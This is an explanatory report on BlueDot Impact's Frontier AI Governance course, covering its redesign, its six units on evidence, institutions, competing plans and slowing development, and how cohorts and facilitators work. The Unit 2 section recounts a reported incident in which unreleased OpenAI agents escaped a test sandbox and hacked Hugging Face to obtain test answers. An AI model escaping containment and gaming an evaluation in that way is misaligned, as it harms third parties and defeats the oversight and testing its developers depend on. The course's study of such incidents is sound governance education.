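# BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course: redesign, curriculum, cohorts and reception

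## What the course is and how it replaced the earlier one

Frontier AI Governance is a free online course from the nonprofit BlueDot Impact about how governments and other institutions might steer frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Participants join a small group called a cohort, prepare with readings and exercises, and then meet for live discussion. They finish in either six days or six weeks. The course takes around 40 hours and requires no technical qualification, according to its web page, *Frontier AI Governance*, as of November 2026.

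BlueDot Impact uses "AI governance" to mean the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how AI develops and how people use it. Inside a company, the term usually refers to the rules and audits that keep the firm's own use of AI lawful, but the course page explicitly excludes corporate compliance and internal AI-use policies. *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?*, a BlueDot blog post from early 2026, directs people elsewhere if they want to comply with ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation), help an employer comply with the European Union's AI Act, or are mainly interested in AI ethics, such as bias in hiring tools. BlueDot wanted applicants to have in mind the question "how should we govern AI systems that might be smarter than humans", so the post concentrates on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches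 or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

BlueDot Impact began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. A handful of people there wanted to work on AI safety and, BlueDot says, found no courses and few people to talk to. They founded the organisation in August 2022, moved it to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, according to BlueDot's job advertisement *AI Governance Specialist* (2023) and its *About us* page. Much of its funding has come from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)*, published by Open Philanthropy, records a grant of about $5 million over two years. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a later grant of $25,649,888 over three years, which is presumably the $25 million BlueDot says it raised in 2025. In late 2025, when the new governance course was due,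 BlueDot described itself as a team of five. By late November 2026, it reported 20 staff and $71 million in total funding.

### The earlier course

Governance began as an optional week in BlueDot's course on AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The old job advertisement says that demand for the topic led to a standalone course in 2022, while BlueDot's own timeline dates its expansion into governance to 2023, though both may be right. BlueDot's announcement of the governance course starting in July 2023 said that members of the team behind the previous version had founded BlueDot. In the same announcement, BlueDot renamed the course website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals.

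By 2024 the course lasted twelve weeks. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* describes eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project. In each of the first eight weeks, participants spent two to three hours on readings and exercises and two hours on a facilitated video call with about five others. In the project phase they chose their own topic, worked alone and met weekly for feedback. The whole course took roughly 60 hours, at around five hours a week. BlueDot planned a new intake every three to four months. Participation was free, but graduates could pay what they liked at the end towards the cost, which BlueDot put at roughly £600 per person.

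Even then, BlueDot discouraged people who wanted to learn how to deploy AI safely in a business, so the course excluded corporate compliance before BlueDot renamed it.

BlueDot also ran a compressed version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which taught an adapted form of the same curriculum over five days, Monday to Friday. Each day had two hours of independent study and a 90-minute discussion. BlueDot advertised this as around 15 hours, though the daily figures add up to 17.5. It expected participants to start with more knowledge. They were to have taken an introductory course on transformative AI, or its equivalent, and to know how a bill becomes a law. Six rounds ran or were due to run in January and February 2025, with the last starting on 24 February.

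Luke Drago, who had taken the course before joining BlueDot as its governance specialist, redesigned the curriculum in his first month and then cut delivery from 12 weeks to 5, according to BlueDot Impact's *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, a mid-2025 job advertisement that survives as a repost on a job board. BlueDot cited his work there as an example of what the job could lead to, and gave no date for either change. The wording suggests 2024, but the Fast-Track page was still directing people with less time to a 12-week course in early 2025. BlueDot may have run both lengths for a while, or simply not updated the page. In either case, Drago shortened the earlier course, so the five-week format predates the later redesign.

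### The 2025 plan

BlueDot Impact redesigned the course because of how fast it thought AI was progressing. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even specialists. In an undated blog post from mid-2025, BlueDot wrote that it had then reviewed its courses closely and found them not comprehensive enough for what was coming.

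Staff next interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety and read published strategies for the field. They asked how soon AI could pose major risks, how costly it would be to keep such systems under control, and how quickly the most advanced capabilities would spread to bad actors. They also asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Interviewees who worried most about bad actors leaned towards central government control over the training and release of AI, while those who worried most about concentrated power leaned towards decentralising training and making society more resilient to the consequences.

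BlueDot responded by borrowing the idea of defence in depth from nuclear and aviation safety. A reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safe control rods, so that no single failure leads to disaster. BlueDot sorted most AI safety work into five similar layers.

| Layer | Aim | Examples BlueDot gave |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Controls on computing power, domestic regulation, treaties |
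| Detect | Find out what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Capability tests, model audits, research into how models work internally |
| Constrain | Keep systems under control even if they have dangerous capabilities | Alignment and control techniques, defences against jailbreaks |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response |
| Adapt | Get through the social upheaval with broad prosperity | Economic reform, new forms of governance |

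The scheme has a fairly clear appeal for a course provider, because BlueDot could train people for every layer without deciding which of its experts was right. It also argued that nobody knows in advance which safeguards will hold. It is less clear that the scheme settles the experts' disagreement. BlueDot conceded that people would differ fiercely over what counts as "dangerous" and suggested that the real debate was how thick each layer should be. But someone who wants fully decentralised training would make the "prevent" layer very thin, and someone who wants government control would build most of the defence there, so the original dispute would remain. That seems acceptable in a plan for a set of courses, which has to introduce the options, but much less so in a policy.

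From the layers BlueDot derived a portfolio with three levels:

- The first level was Future of AI, a two-hour introduction open to everyone.
- The second had four parallel courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people building protective infrastructure, and Technical AI Safety for machine-learning engineers.
- The third would consist of intensive programmes on narrower problems, which BlueDot left for its future specialists to define.

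BlueDot planned to launch the second level first, starting in late 2025, and the rest over the next year. It thought all five layers needed governance, whereas it tied technical safety to at least two. The plan contained no syllabus for the governance course. BlueDot wrote only that the course would serve people shaping governance "at corporate, national and international levels", and left the design to someone it had yet to hire.

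### The governance specialist

That person was to be the first of the new specialists. The advertisement divided the job by share of time:

- Strategy, 20%: map the work under way in AI governance, find the bottlenecks and choose which to tackle.
- Recruitment, 20%: find and assess promising candidates.
- Training, 30%: design courses with leading experts and run them every one to four weeks.
- Placement, 30%: connect graduates with jobs, get to know hiring managers and track what graduates go on to do.

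Course design was thus under a third of the work, and BlueDot described courses in the advertisement as "just one tool". Its advertisement for a similar post in late 2023, first titled "Course Designer (Policy)", had focused on the curriculum and on training for the UK government. By 2025 BlueDot was looking for someone to run a pipeline into governance jobs, with a course as one part of it. This helps to explain why BlueDot is so interested in what applicants to the later course will do afterwards.

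BlueDot wanted one to three people, each to work independently on a different aspect of governance, and expected to make its first offers in early August 2025. It seems to have been keen to hire, since it raised the advertised salary from £70,000–£100,000 a year in a version reposted on 16 July to £80,000–£120,000 by 5 August.

### From the old name to the new one

The old course did not end on any announced date. It faded out over about a year, and the new one came into view gradually:

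- In April 2025 BlueDot updated the old curriculum, according to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025), where the readings stayed open to anyone.
- At some point BlueDot Impact merged AI Safety Fundamentals and its other course sites into bluedot.org. It gave three reasons: simpler navigation, less duplicated technical work and a clearer identity. The announcement is undated.
- In July 2025 an effective altruism opportunities board carried BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* as a self-paced programme, with no live cohort.
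- In late 2025 BlueDot wrote that it had launched AGI Strategy two months earlier. The same post does not mention a new governance course.
- In January 2026 BlueDot was taking applications for an "AI Governance Course" in five-day and five-week formats, with a deadline of 15 February.
- On 14 February 2026 Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, listed the "(Frontier) AI Governance Course" among four courses that BlueDot was running. This is the earliest dated use of the new name to have come to light, and the brackets suggest that the name was still settling.
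- On 20 March 2026 the course page had the title Frontier AI Governance and an application deadline of 5 April. The copy is in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track*, an entry on a reference site.

The March copy is also the best evidence that the new course replaced the earlier one. Longterm Wiki saved it from the governance course's old AI Safety Fundamentals address, so links to the earlier course led to the new one. The page had a banner at the top welcoming visitors from the old site.

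No launch announcement has turned up, either among the titles in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which covers the blog's early 2026 posts, or among the posts BlueDot published between April and November. BlueDot could have announced the course late in 2025, but there is no evidence that a cohort met under the new design that year. The round with the February 2026 deadline may have been the first to use it, or may equally have been another run of the five-week course that Drago left behind. The advertised formats fit both possibilities.

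It is also unclear who designed the course, or whether the 2025 search for a specialist led to a hire. In late November 2026, BlueDot's team page listed job titles for technical AI safety, AGI strategy and biosecurity, but none that mentioned governance. This is weak evidence, because the head of courses or someone with a broader title could run the course, and a specialist could have joined and left in the intervening fifteen months.

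The wider portfolio also departed from the plan. Three of the four planned second-level courses were running by February 2026, but Defensive Engineering was not. The fourth course on Landes's list was instead Biosecurity, a subject BlueDot had taught since 2023.

The governance course kept changing after it was renamed. In May 2026, the outline shown with *Finding Your Leverage Point*, BlueDot Impact's page for the last of the course's six units, still had three topics marked "[wip]", for work in progress. In July, BlueDot Impact described the course as 25 hours long, well under half the length of the old twelve-week programme. By November it described the course as 40 hours long, but the separate four-week project had not returned.

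## What the six units teach

As of early December 2026, participants first learn to judge evidence about frontier AI, find out who could act on it, compare plans for governing frontier AI, and test those plans against very rapid AI progress. They then take a position on a disputed question and write a plan for themselves. BlueDot publishes the reading lists, the exercises and some commentary by whoever wrote the course, but there is no known public record of the cohorts' live discussions. The syllabus is therefore good evidence of what participants prepare, but only weak evidence of what they discuss.

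### Units 1 and 2: judging the evidence and finding who can act

Unit 1 is about how far to trust claims about what frontier AI can do. Many of these claims rest on evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. In BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations*, participants have to separate evidence that a model can do something from evidence that it will, and consider how well a test result carries over to the real world. Séb Krier argues in an essay that the danger of a capability depends on where and how people deploy it.

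They then look closely at one method, the "time horizon" measure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a chosen success rate. The same model has a shorter horizon at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Someone deciding whether to hand routine work to AI would want the 80% figure, while someone worried about cyberattacks might care more about the 50% figure, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

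Participants use the dashboards of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to compare three frontier models across several benchmarks (standard tests) and see where the rankings change. They also examine the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many results into one score, and work out how to explain it to a policymaker in 30 seconds and what they would leave out. In an essay on "jagged" capabilities, Helen Toner warns against taking uneven performance as a sign of slow progress. This material is meant to help participants read system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In June 2026, the outline shown with BlueDot Impact's *Contested Questions in AI Governance* had a separate page on system cards and an exercise titled "Briefings" at the end of the unit.

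Unit 2 covers the people who might use such evidence. It opens with an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the legal think tank LawAI, OpenAI was testing unreleased AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents escaped through an unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Participants read a legal analysis that finds it "unclear" whether any existing law required anyone to report the incident.

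In BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, participants distinguish legal authority to act from the staff, access and technical skill needed to do it. For example, a regulator might have the right to demand a company's test results but nobody able to interpret them, while a government laboratory might have the experts but depend on companies' goodwill for access. BlueDot expects most institutions to have one without the other, and treats this gap as the place to look for opportunities.

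The other required readings cover:

- the policymakers' summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026
- common features of companies' safety policies, including the conditions under which they would halt development
- openings for US federal legislation through 2027
- China's use of standards and evaluations in place of statute
- what the UK could do through its AI Security Institute without a new law

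The exercise, at least in August, was BlueDot Impact's *Exercise: Map it out*, and BlueDot returns to the resulting map of institutions in Unit 5. In Unit 2, BlueDot also makes a rare reference to the live sessions, recalling that participants in the Unit 1 discussion sat on a fictional oversight board with a kind of government-backed authority that no such body yet has.

### Unit 3: competing proposals

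Unit 3, *Visions of Victory*, bears most directly on what governments should do. It starts with *Radical Optionality*, a strategy for acting without knowing which future is coming. Participants then place that strategy on a map from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that sorts nine "strategic visions" for governing advanced AI along two axes.

One axis runs from private to government control, and the other from centralised to distributed development. A single state-run project would be governmental and centralised, whereas one company far ahead of its rivals would be private and centralised. Many competing firms would be private and distributed, and several governments each running their own programme would be governmental and distributed. (These examples illustrate the axes and are not IAPS's names for its visions.)

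IAPS rates each vision on four things:

- takeover risk, presumably meaning takeover by AI, since human power grabs seem to belong under the third rating
- war risk
- power concentration
- feasibility

It makes sense to rate these separately, because a centralised project may find it easier to stop a dangerous experiment but also puts a great deal of power in a few hands and may provoke rivals. Feasibility is a separate question, since a vision could do well on all three dangers and have no chance of happening. The ratings don't determine how much extra risk of war is worth accepting for a lower risk of takeover, so two people could agree on every rating and still choose different visions. BlueDot partly avoids this problem by assigning the report's section on policy objectives worth pursuing under any vision.

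The remaining required reading, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, analyses five US proposals by their assumptions about who oversees AI, who takes part and whether the mechanism would work. An optional paper by Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock has a simpler scheme than IAPS's, with three routes: a moratorium, a "Leviathan" (a powerful central authority) and defensive acceleration (speeding up protective technology).

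### Plan S against Plan A

In the unit's central exercise, BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, participants assume that international coordination is possible and choose between two policies. Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", is a moratorium on frontier development. Under Plan A, developers continue only while they meet safety conditions that others can verify.

Both plans come from AI 2040, a scenario with several branches. BlueDot notes that AI 2040 sympathises with S but recommends A, so the course adds a treaty summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates a halt, to give participants the case for S from a supporter. Participants then trace each plan's route to a good outcome and identify its hardest dependency and worst failure. The definitions of the two plans and other course readings suggest some answers.

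Under Plan S, governments agree to ban the training of more capable systems and enforce the ban, probably by controlling the specialised chips that training requires. If the ban holds, nobody builds a system they cannot control, and researchers and governments gain time to find a safe way forward. A good outcome depends on how they use that time, because if safety research stalled during a ten-year halt, the halt would only postpone the problem.

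The hardest requirement of Plan S is probably enforcement against a state or company that does not want to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a separate MIRI research agenda, calls for an "Off Switch", the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. Its open questions include how to win support from different actors, what features the switch needs and how the computing requirements of frontier AI will change. The last seems especially important because chip controls work only while dangerous systems need large numbers of chips. According to BlueDot's Unit 5 material, models of 70 billion parameters or more can already be trained on decentralised consumer hardware. Such models are probably well short of the frontier, but the trend makes Plan S harder to enforce.

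The worst failure would be a secret project that continues while everyone else stops, because the least cautious developer would then lead with nobody close enough to respond. The moratorium could also collapse after years of improvement in chips and ideas. Capabilities could then jump suddenly as developers used these accumulated improvements, known as an "overhang".

Under Plan A, developers keep improving their systems, but each step requires evidence that it is safe enough, and rival states can check that everyone is following the same rules. People get some of the benefits in the meantime, and safety researchers can study more capable systems. The hardest requirement is a reliable safety test. Somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough, and much of Unit 1 is about why evaluations may fail to show that a system meets that standard. Plan S relies on such tests much less while the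 ban lasts, because inspectors only need to establish whether a prohibited training run is taking place. Plan S would eventually need them to decide when to restart development.

Plan A's worst failure would be for a dangerous system to pass the test, since it would then have official approval and probably be widely deployed. Political pressure could cause the same failure more slowly if governments relaxed the standard each time a rival seemed to be catching up.

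The comparison is less clear on concentration of power. A general ban is blunt, so it is hard to use to favour one company over another, but it may need harsher enforcement. Plan A needs a body to approve or refuse systems, and that body would be an obvious target for lobbying and capture.

BlueDot also asks what both plans would need before a crisis. The answer is mostly verification: records of where the chips are, inspectors with access to data centres, and ways to confirm what a rival is training without exposing its secrets. This work is useful because governments could start on all of it before choosing a plan.

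The choice seems to depend on whether people can recognise a dangerous system in time. Those who doubt it should lean towards S, and those who think some developers would evade a worldwide ban should lean towards A. MIRI's agenda finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario it considers except the halt.

Participants may also reject both plans if they name a premise the plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it. This is a real concession because the exercise assumes that states can coordinate and that frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify such measures. Unit 4 includes support for doubting the first assumption, but most of the support for doubting the second is in optional readings.

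### Units 4 to 6: acceleration, disputed questions and a personal plan

Unit 4 tests the plans against an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. The scenario in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* comes from Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought expects such a period to force many decisions that are hard to reverse, about issues such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral standing of digital beings. It argues that people cannot always leave these decisions to future AI systems and should prepare now.

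To judge whether an explosion is likely, participants read CSET's competing models of automated research and OpenAI's account of its own internal work, which BlueDot considers the closest thing to evidence. BlueDot warns that more code and more experiments may not speed up progress proportionately, because people and computing power can remain bottlenecks, and that safety research may not accelerate as much as capability research.

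*Superintelligence Strategy* drops the assumption that states will cooperate and proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. The course author thinks this roughly describes the present situation, but objects that the red lines are unclear, that states would struggle to observe each other's projects, and that sabotage only delays progress. MIRI's agenda lists a similar world of threatened sabotage as one of its unacceptable scenarios.

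The physicist Michael Nielsen questions whether control of AI is the right thing to worry about. He thinks the basic danger is the power that deep understanding of the world gives to anyone who has it, including "recipes for ruin". If he is right, Plan A could achieve its goals and still end in disaster, because a perfectly obedient system could supply such a recipe. In an essay on abstract agents, Richard Ngo argues that centralised agents are more efficient and distributed agents more robust. The course author applies this idea to governance and makes clear that the application is not Ngo's.

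In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise: Governance Under Acceleration*, participants assume that an explosion has begun, find where their preferred approach first fails and try to fix it. Under Plan A, for example, if tests take months and new systems arrive every few weeks, the approving body must either block nearly everything, which amounts to Plan S, or approve systems it has not properly examined. An automatic halt might help, but whoever controlled the trigger would have enormous power. Participants then write a one-page brief on how their proposal must change to keep working and what trade-offs that would involve.

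In Unit 5, *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, BlueDot Impact asks participants to take a position on a contested question. The readings include a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Participants also read OpenAI's report on how it paced its own work, MIRI's draft treaty, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which BlueDot describes as a company's conditional promise. In another reading, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one developer from collective restraint and considers who should have the authority to let a project proceed.

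Nick Bostrom and Nora Belrose supply the objections. Participants test their preferred mechanism by asking whether it would delay important benefits, obstruct safety work, create an overhang or concentrate power. They then write roughly one page on what they would restrict, who would decide, on what evidence, and what would allow work to restart. BlueDot allots two hours to the nine readings. Several are extracts, but two hours still seems short for a list that includes treaty articles and a company's full operational commitments.

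The other finished question concerns open weights. A model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training, and publishing them lets anyone run and modify the model. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* treats the question of whether to be open as settled, because so many good open models already exist. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Nathan Lambert estimates that open models stay six to nine months behind closed ones, and Ryan Greenblatt sets out conditions under which releasing weights would become too dangerous. Participants state their position, say what would change their mind, and check that their position fits the strategic vision they chose in Unit 3.

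That last check is worthwhile. For instance, someone who favours a moratorium enforced through chips has to explain what happens to the powerful models that people have already downloaded.

Unit 6 is mostly writing. BlueDot Impact suggests that participants spend about 20 minutes on what they now believe, 15 on what needs doing and 25 on what they should do themselves. They name two or three uncertainties that would significantly change their views, and three to five pieces of work that matter. They also imagine receiving a $1 million grant, or looking back from a catastrophe in 2030. They end with an action for the next 30 days and a six-month plan, and other participants, friends or the AI model Claude then look for flaws in them.

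### What changed from the earlier course

The earlier course gave participants much more background. Its unit *How AI Systems Work* explained what a neural network and a large language model are, and the new course has no equivalent. *The AI Policy Toolkit* assigned readings on historical cases of technology governance and international agreements. *Governance at Frontier AI Companies* was a whole unit on corporate structures and safety policies, which the new course covers in a few readings in Units 2 and 5.

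The biggest loss is probably the survey of existing law. In BlueDot Impact's *How AI is Governed Today*, participants used a global regulatory tracker and a comparison of national strategies, and read about California's vetoed AI safety bill. The optional material covered the EU's AI Act, Chinese regulation, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Unit 2 focuses more sharply on who could act, but someone who finishes it may know less about what the law says in most countries.

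BlueDot Impact's *Proposals to Govern AI* is the closest ancestor of Unit 3. It had eight required readings, including *A Narrow Path* and *Keep The Future Human*, but its published list has no exercise that makes two of them compete. Several older readings survive in the new course, though none of those on the December lists for Units 2 to 5 is required:

| Reading | Earlier course | December 2026 |
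|---|---|---|
| *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* | Required | Optional, Unit 5 |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (title varies slightly) | Required | Optional, Unit 3 |
| *AI governance needs a theory of victory* | Required | Optional, Unit 3 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Required | Optional, Unit 5 |
| *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* | Optional | Optional, Unit 5 |

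The first two were also among only three readings in the compressed Fast-Track version of the unit, BlueDot Impact's *Proposals to Govern AI*, so BlueDot has demoted material it recently considered essential. The old career unit, BlueDot Impact's *Contributing to AI Governance*, consisted largely of career profiles and project ideas, while participants in Unit 6 write their own plan.

### Revisions during 2026

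BlueDot kept most of Unit 2 between March and December. BlueDot's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* listed six readings in March, and five were still required in December. The sixth, Miles Brundage's argument that AI policy is now in "triage mode", had become optional. BlueDot had also added the Hugging Face analysis to the required list and three other pieces to the optional one.

Unit 3 changed more. In March, BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* contained two versions of the IAPS framework and the CSET paper. By December, *Radical Optionality* came first and the shorter IAPS piece was optional. Participants now read about a strategy before they read the IAPS framework, so a single think tank's categories shape the unit less.

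In March, Nielsen's *Which Future?* was required reading in Unit 4, BlueDot Impact's *Reframing the debate*, and his critique of alignment as a goal was optional. By December, the critique was required and *Which Future?* was optional.

The three topics left unfinished in May all belong to Unit 5. They are how much direct control governments should have over AGI, the prospects for international governance, and how to handle the geopolitics of catastrophic dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and military uses). All three were still unfinished on 27 August in the outline shown with BlueDot Impact's *Argue it out (with yourself)*, and no finished page for any of them had been found by early December. BlueDot may have dropped them or may still be writing them. Some of the material appears in the Plan S exercise and the MIRI treaty, which both deal with international agreement.

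The commentary in the finished material also doesn't always match the reading lists, which suggests that BlueDot changed the lists without fully updating the commentary. On the page about slowing development, BlueDot introduces "the four short readings at the top", but two of the four it then describes are further down the list. In Unit 4, the course author refers back to a reading about coups that is now optional.

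### Balance of views and countries

The required readings include serious disagreement about what to do. Bostrom and Belrose argue against slowing development, Kapoor and colleagues give defenders of open models a framework, and Nielsen doubts the frame that most of the other authors share. The required readings include much less disagreement about whether AI will soon be powerful enough to need exceptional measures. The fullest alternative view, *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, is optional. BlueDot notes that it reaches policies close to those in *Radical Optionality* from a very different forecast. That seems a good reason to require it, because participants would see which policies make sense under both forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's case that the "AI race" narrative rests on thin evidence is also optional, although Unit 4 relies heavily on the idea that states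 are racing.

The earlier course did slightly better on this point. In BlueDot Impact's *The Promise and Perils of AI*, one of the seven required readings argued that transformative AI is very hard to achieve. The optional readings included an economist's doubts about productivity gains and articles on wrongful arrests and military targeting in Gaza. The new lists include almost nothing on such present-day harms, in keeping with the narrower focus on AGI.

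BlueDot Impact acknowledges that the course draws heavily on US examples, alongside material on the UK, the EU, China and international coordination. Unit 2 has a reasonable spread, with required readings on China and the UK. Elsewhere the US dominates. CSET examines five US proposals, the employees' statement appeals to the US government, and the company documents come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unit 5 adds a reading on China's open-weight models, though partly for what they mean for US policy.

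The EU gets the least coverage of the places BlueDot names. No reading on the December lists for Units 2 to 5 is explicitly about the EU. BlueDot has also dropped the earlier course's optional readings on the Global South. Participants from elsewhere can include their own institutions in the mapping exercise, but they would have to find most of the material themselves.

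## How the cohorts run and who leads them

### Hours and pace

For each of the six units, BlueDot Impact expects four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour live discussion. Participants therefore spend six to seven hours per day over six days, or the same number of hours per week over six weeks. The total is 36 to 42 hours, hence "around 40". BlueDot Impact's November homepage gives a range of 25 to 40 hours for its cohort courses, so the governance course is at the top of that range.

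In July 2026, BlueDot Impact still had a much lighter course on its site:

| | July 2026 description | November 2026 description |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 25 hours | Around 40 hours |
| Pace | 5 days or 5 weeks | 6 days or 6 weeks |
| Preparation per unit | 2–3 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Discussion per unit | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Previous course | AGI Strategy recommended | None required |

Nearly all the extra time is private study. Discussion goes from ten hours to twelve, while preparation roughly doubles.

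The July text was probably already out of date. A BlueDot Impact outline saved on 1 May had six units, too many for five days at one a day. The three parts of Unit 4 alone required 4 hours 40 minutes of preparation, which is within the current range and far above the two to three hours in the July text. The course therefore seems to have grown by May at the latest. In July, BlueDot also still claimed to have trained 5,000 people, although Longterm Wiki's summary of a March page already gives a figure of over 6,000 alumni.

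BlueDot no longer recommends taking AGI Strategy, its general introduction to where AI is heading, before the governance course. It now says only that some familiarity with AI capabilities and risks will help, though it also says most people still start with AGI Strategy before they specialise. The governance course no longer has its introductory unit, so a lawyer who comes straight to it may have to learn the basics alone.

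### Who the course is for and how people get in

BlueDot now names three audiences. The first is engineers, researchers, product managers and founders who want to know how their technical skills could inform policy. The second is people with institutional experience in fields such as law, national security, economics, diplomacy and journalism. The third is people who are considering research, a fellowship, further study or a career in AI governance and want to test their interest.

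The description still online in July listed technical professionals considering governance, early-career policy candidates, and policy professionals adding AI expertise. The newer one also includes technical people, but it widens the policy group to take in journalists and economists, and the early-career group no longer has to be heading for policy. It also makes more room for people who want to bring better judgement to their current jobs, whereas BlueDot's 2025 plan for a governance specialist focused mainly on moving graduates into new ones.

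BlueDot Impact reviews applicants. In its guide to running local versions of its courses, BlueDot Impact (2026) says that it has a "high bar" for its facilitated courses and that a local cohort cannot go ahead if too few applicants clear it. The governance course's acceptance rate is not known. Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a recruiter's listing, describes hundreds of applications a week across BlueDot's courses and a search for "top 5% talent", which sounds more like recruiting language than a measured rate. BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, written about the earlier courses, acknowledges that the selection criteria are imperfect and that staff could judge many borderline applicants better after seeing them in the first sessions.

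Discussions have no fixed time. Applicants give their availability, and BlueDot tries to match them with one of many groups across time zones. This is convenient, but it presumably leaves the mix of backgrounds in a cohort partly to chance. An engineer who might learn a lot from civil servants could be placed with other engineers instead.

People who don't get a place can still use much of the material. BlueDot lets anyone run an independent version without asking permission, provided they credit BlueDot, use distinct branding and don't hold BlueDot liable for errors. The guide links to the discussion documents and facilitator templates. Participants in these groups don't get BlueDot's Slack workspace, certificate or career support, and BlueDot doesn't promise them a place on the official course later.

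### One discussion, from reminder to feedback

The best account of a BlueDot session comes from Chris Strahle, a medical doctor and former management consultant who leads biosecurity cohorts. In August 2026 he explained his method to new facilitators in a post on BlueDot Impact's blog. His post is evidence of BlueDot's general practice, but a governance facilitator may do things differently.

Two days before a session, Strahle reminds the group to do the readings and exercises. If an exercise offers several options, he asks who is preparing which, so that they don't all choose the same one. He writes his own answers beforehand because he finds it easier to challenge people constructively when he can compare their answers with his own. He also copies quotations and open questions into a shared document and encourages participants to do the same.

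Participants spend the first few minutes of the session reading and commenting on each other's notes, which Strahle calls "silent updates". He then asks anyone who has come unprepared to leave and reschedule. He used to let unprepared people listen in, but found that this still disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again. He expects participants to have at least done the main readings and spent 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises, enough to explain their work to a partner.

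Participants then work in pairs or small groups in breakout rooms. Strahle checks that each room has started and keeps his microphone off while he listens, staying longest where the conversation is interesting. In the full group he prefers cameras on and microphones open, so people can respond immediately. If someone talks for more than a minute or two, he raises a virtual hand, which gives them two more sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If they carry on, he summarises the point and passes to the next person. Timers in the shared document keep the session moving, though he changes them when a discussion is going well.

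At the end, participants divide up the options for the next exercise and leave feedback, anonymously if they like.

Much of this should suit the governance course. For example, if everyone in a cohort prepared the case for Plan A, they would have little to argue about in the exercise on Plan S and Plan A. A facilitator could prevent that by asking participants in advance which case they were preparing. But the preparation standard may need to be higher, since BlueDot allotted a full hour to the Unit 4 exercise in May.

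Strahle's rule on preparation is stricter than the written policy on the earlier course site. BlueDot Impact's *Policies* told participants to complete the mandatory work and attend every discussion. If they couldn't make their usual slot, they were to join another group that week, and if they missed the week entirely, they were to catch up with their facilitator. BlueDot could issue a written warning or, in very rare cases, remove someone, but it made allowances for illness and emergencies. BlueDot still has an attendance policy, though the older terms may not all apply to the current course.

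### How BlueDot chooses and pays facilitators

BlueDot promises on the current course page that "a Teaching Fellow working in AI governance" will lead each cohort. Its general advertisement for facilitators, *Facilitator*, is undated but mentions AGI Strategy, so it dates from late 2025 or later. BlueDot wants people whose knowledge goes well beyond the curriculum and who have done relevant work, such as research or governance. They should lead by asking questions, and BlueDot rules out those who prefer to lecture or who see the role as easy extra income. Public writing, a strong network and a record of mentoring count in an applicant's favour.

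BlueDot also expects facilitators, who lead cohorts of six to ten people, to spot promising participants and help them find opportunities after the course. It pays facilitators the value of a session for one-to-one mentoring. This could be very useful to an ambitious participant, but it also means that facilitators are partly assessing participants while leading open-ended policy arguments, which might make some participants more cautious about disagreeing.

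The pay is $250 a session, based on three hours of preparation and two of discussion, or $50 an hour. Each additional group adds $150 a session, because the facilitator has already prepared. Over six sessions:

- one group pays 6 × $250 = $1,500
- two groups pay 6 × ($250 + $150) = $2,400

These sums assume that the rates apply to the governance course. The advertisement gives session counts for AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and Biosecurity, but not for this course. The rates probably apply, since BlueDot asks for governance expertise in the advertisement, and its guide to local cohorts covers all four courses and refers to one "normal facilitator rate". The hourly figure is less certain. A facilitator who spent four to five hours preparing, as participants do, would earn about $36 to $42 an hour.

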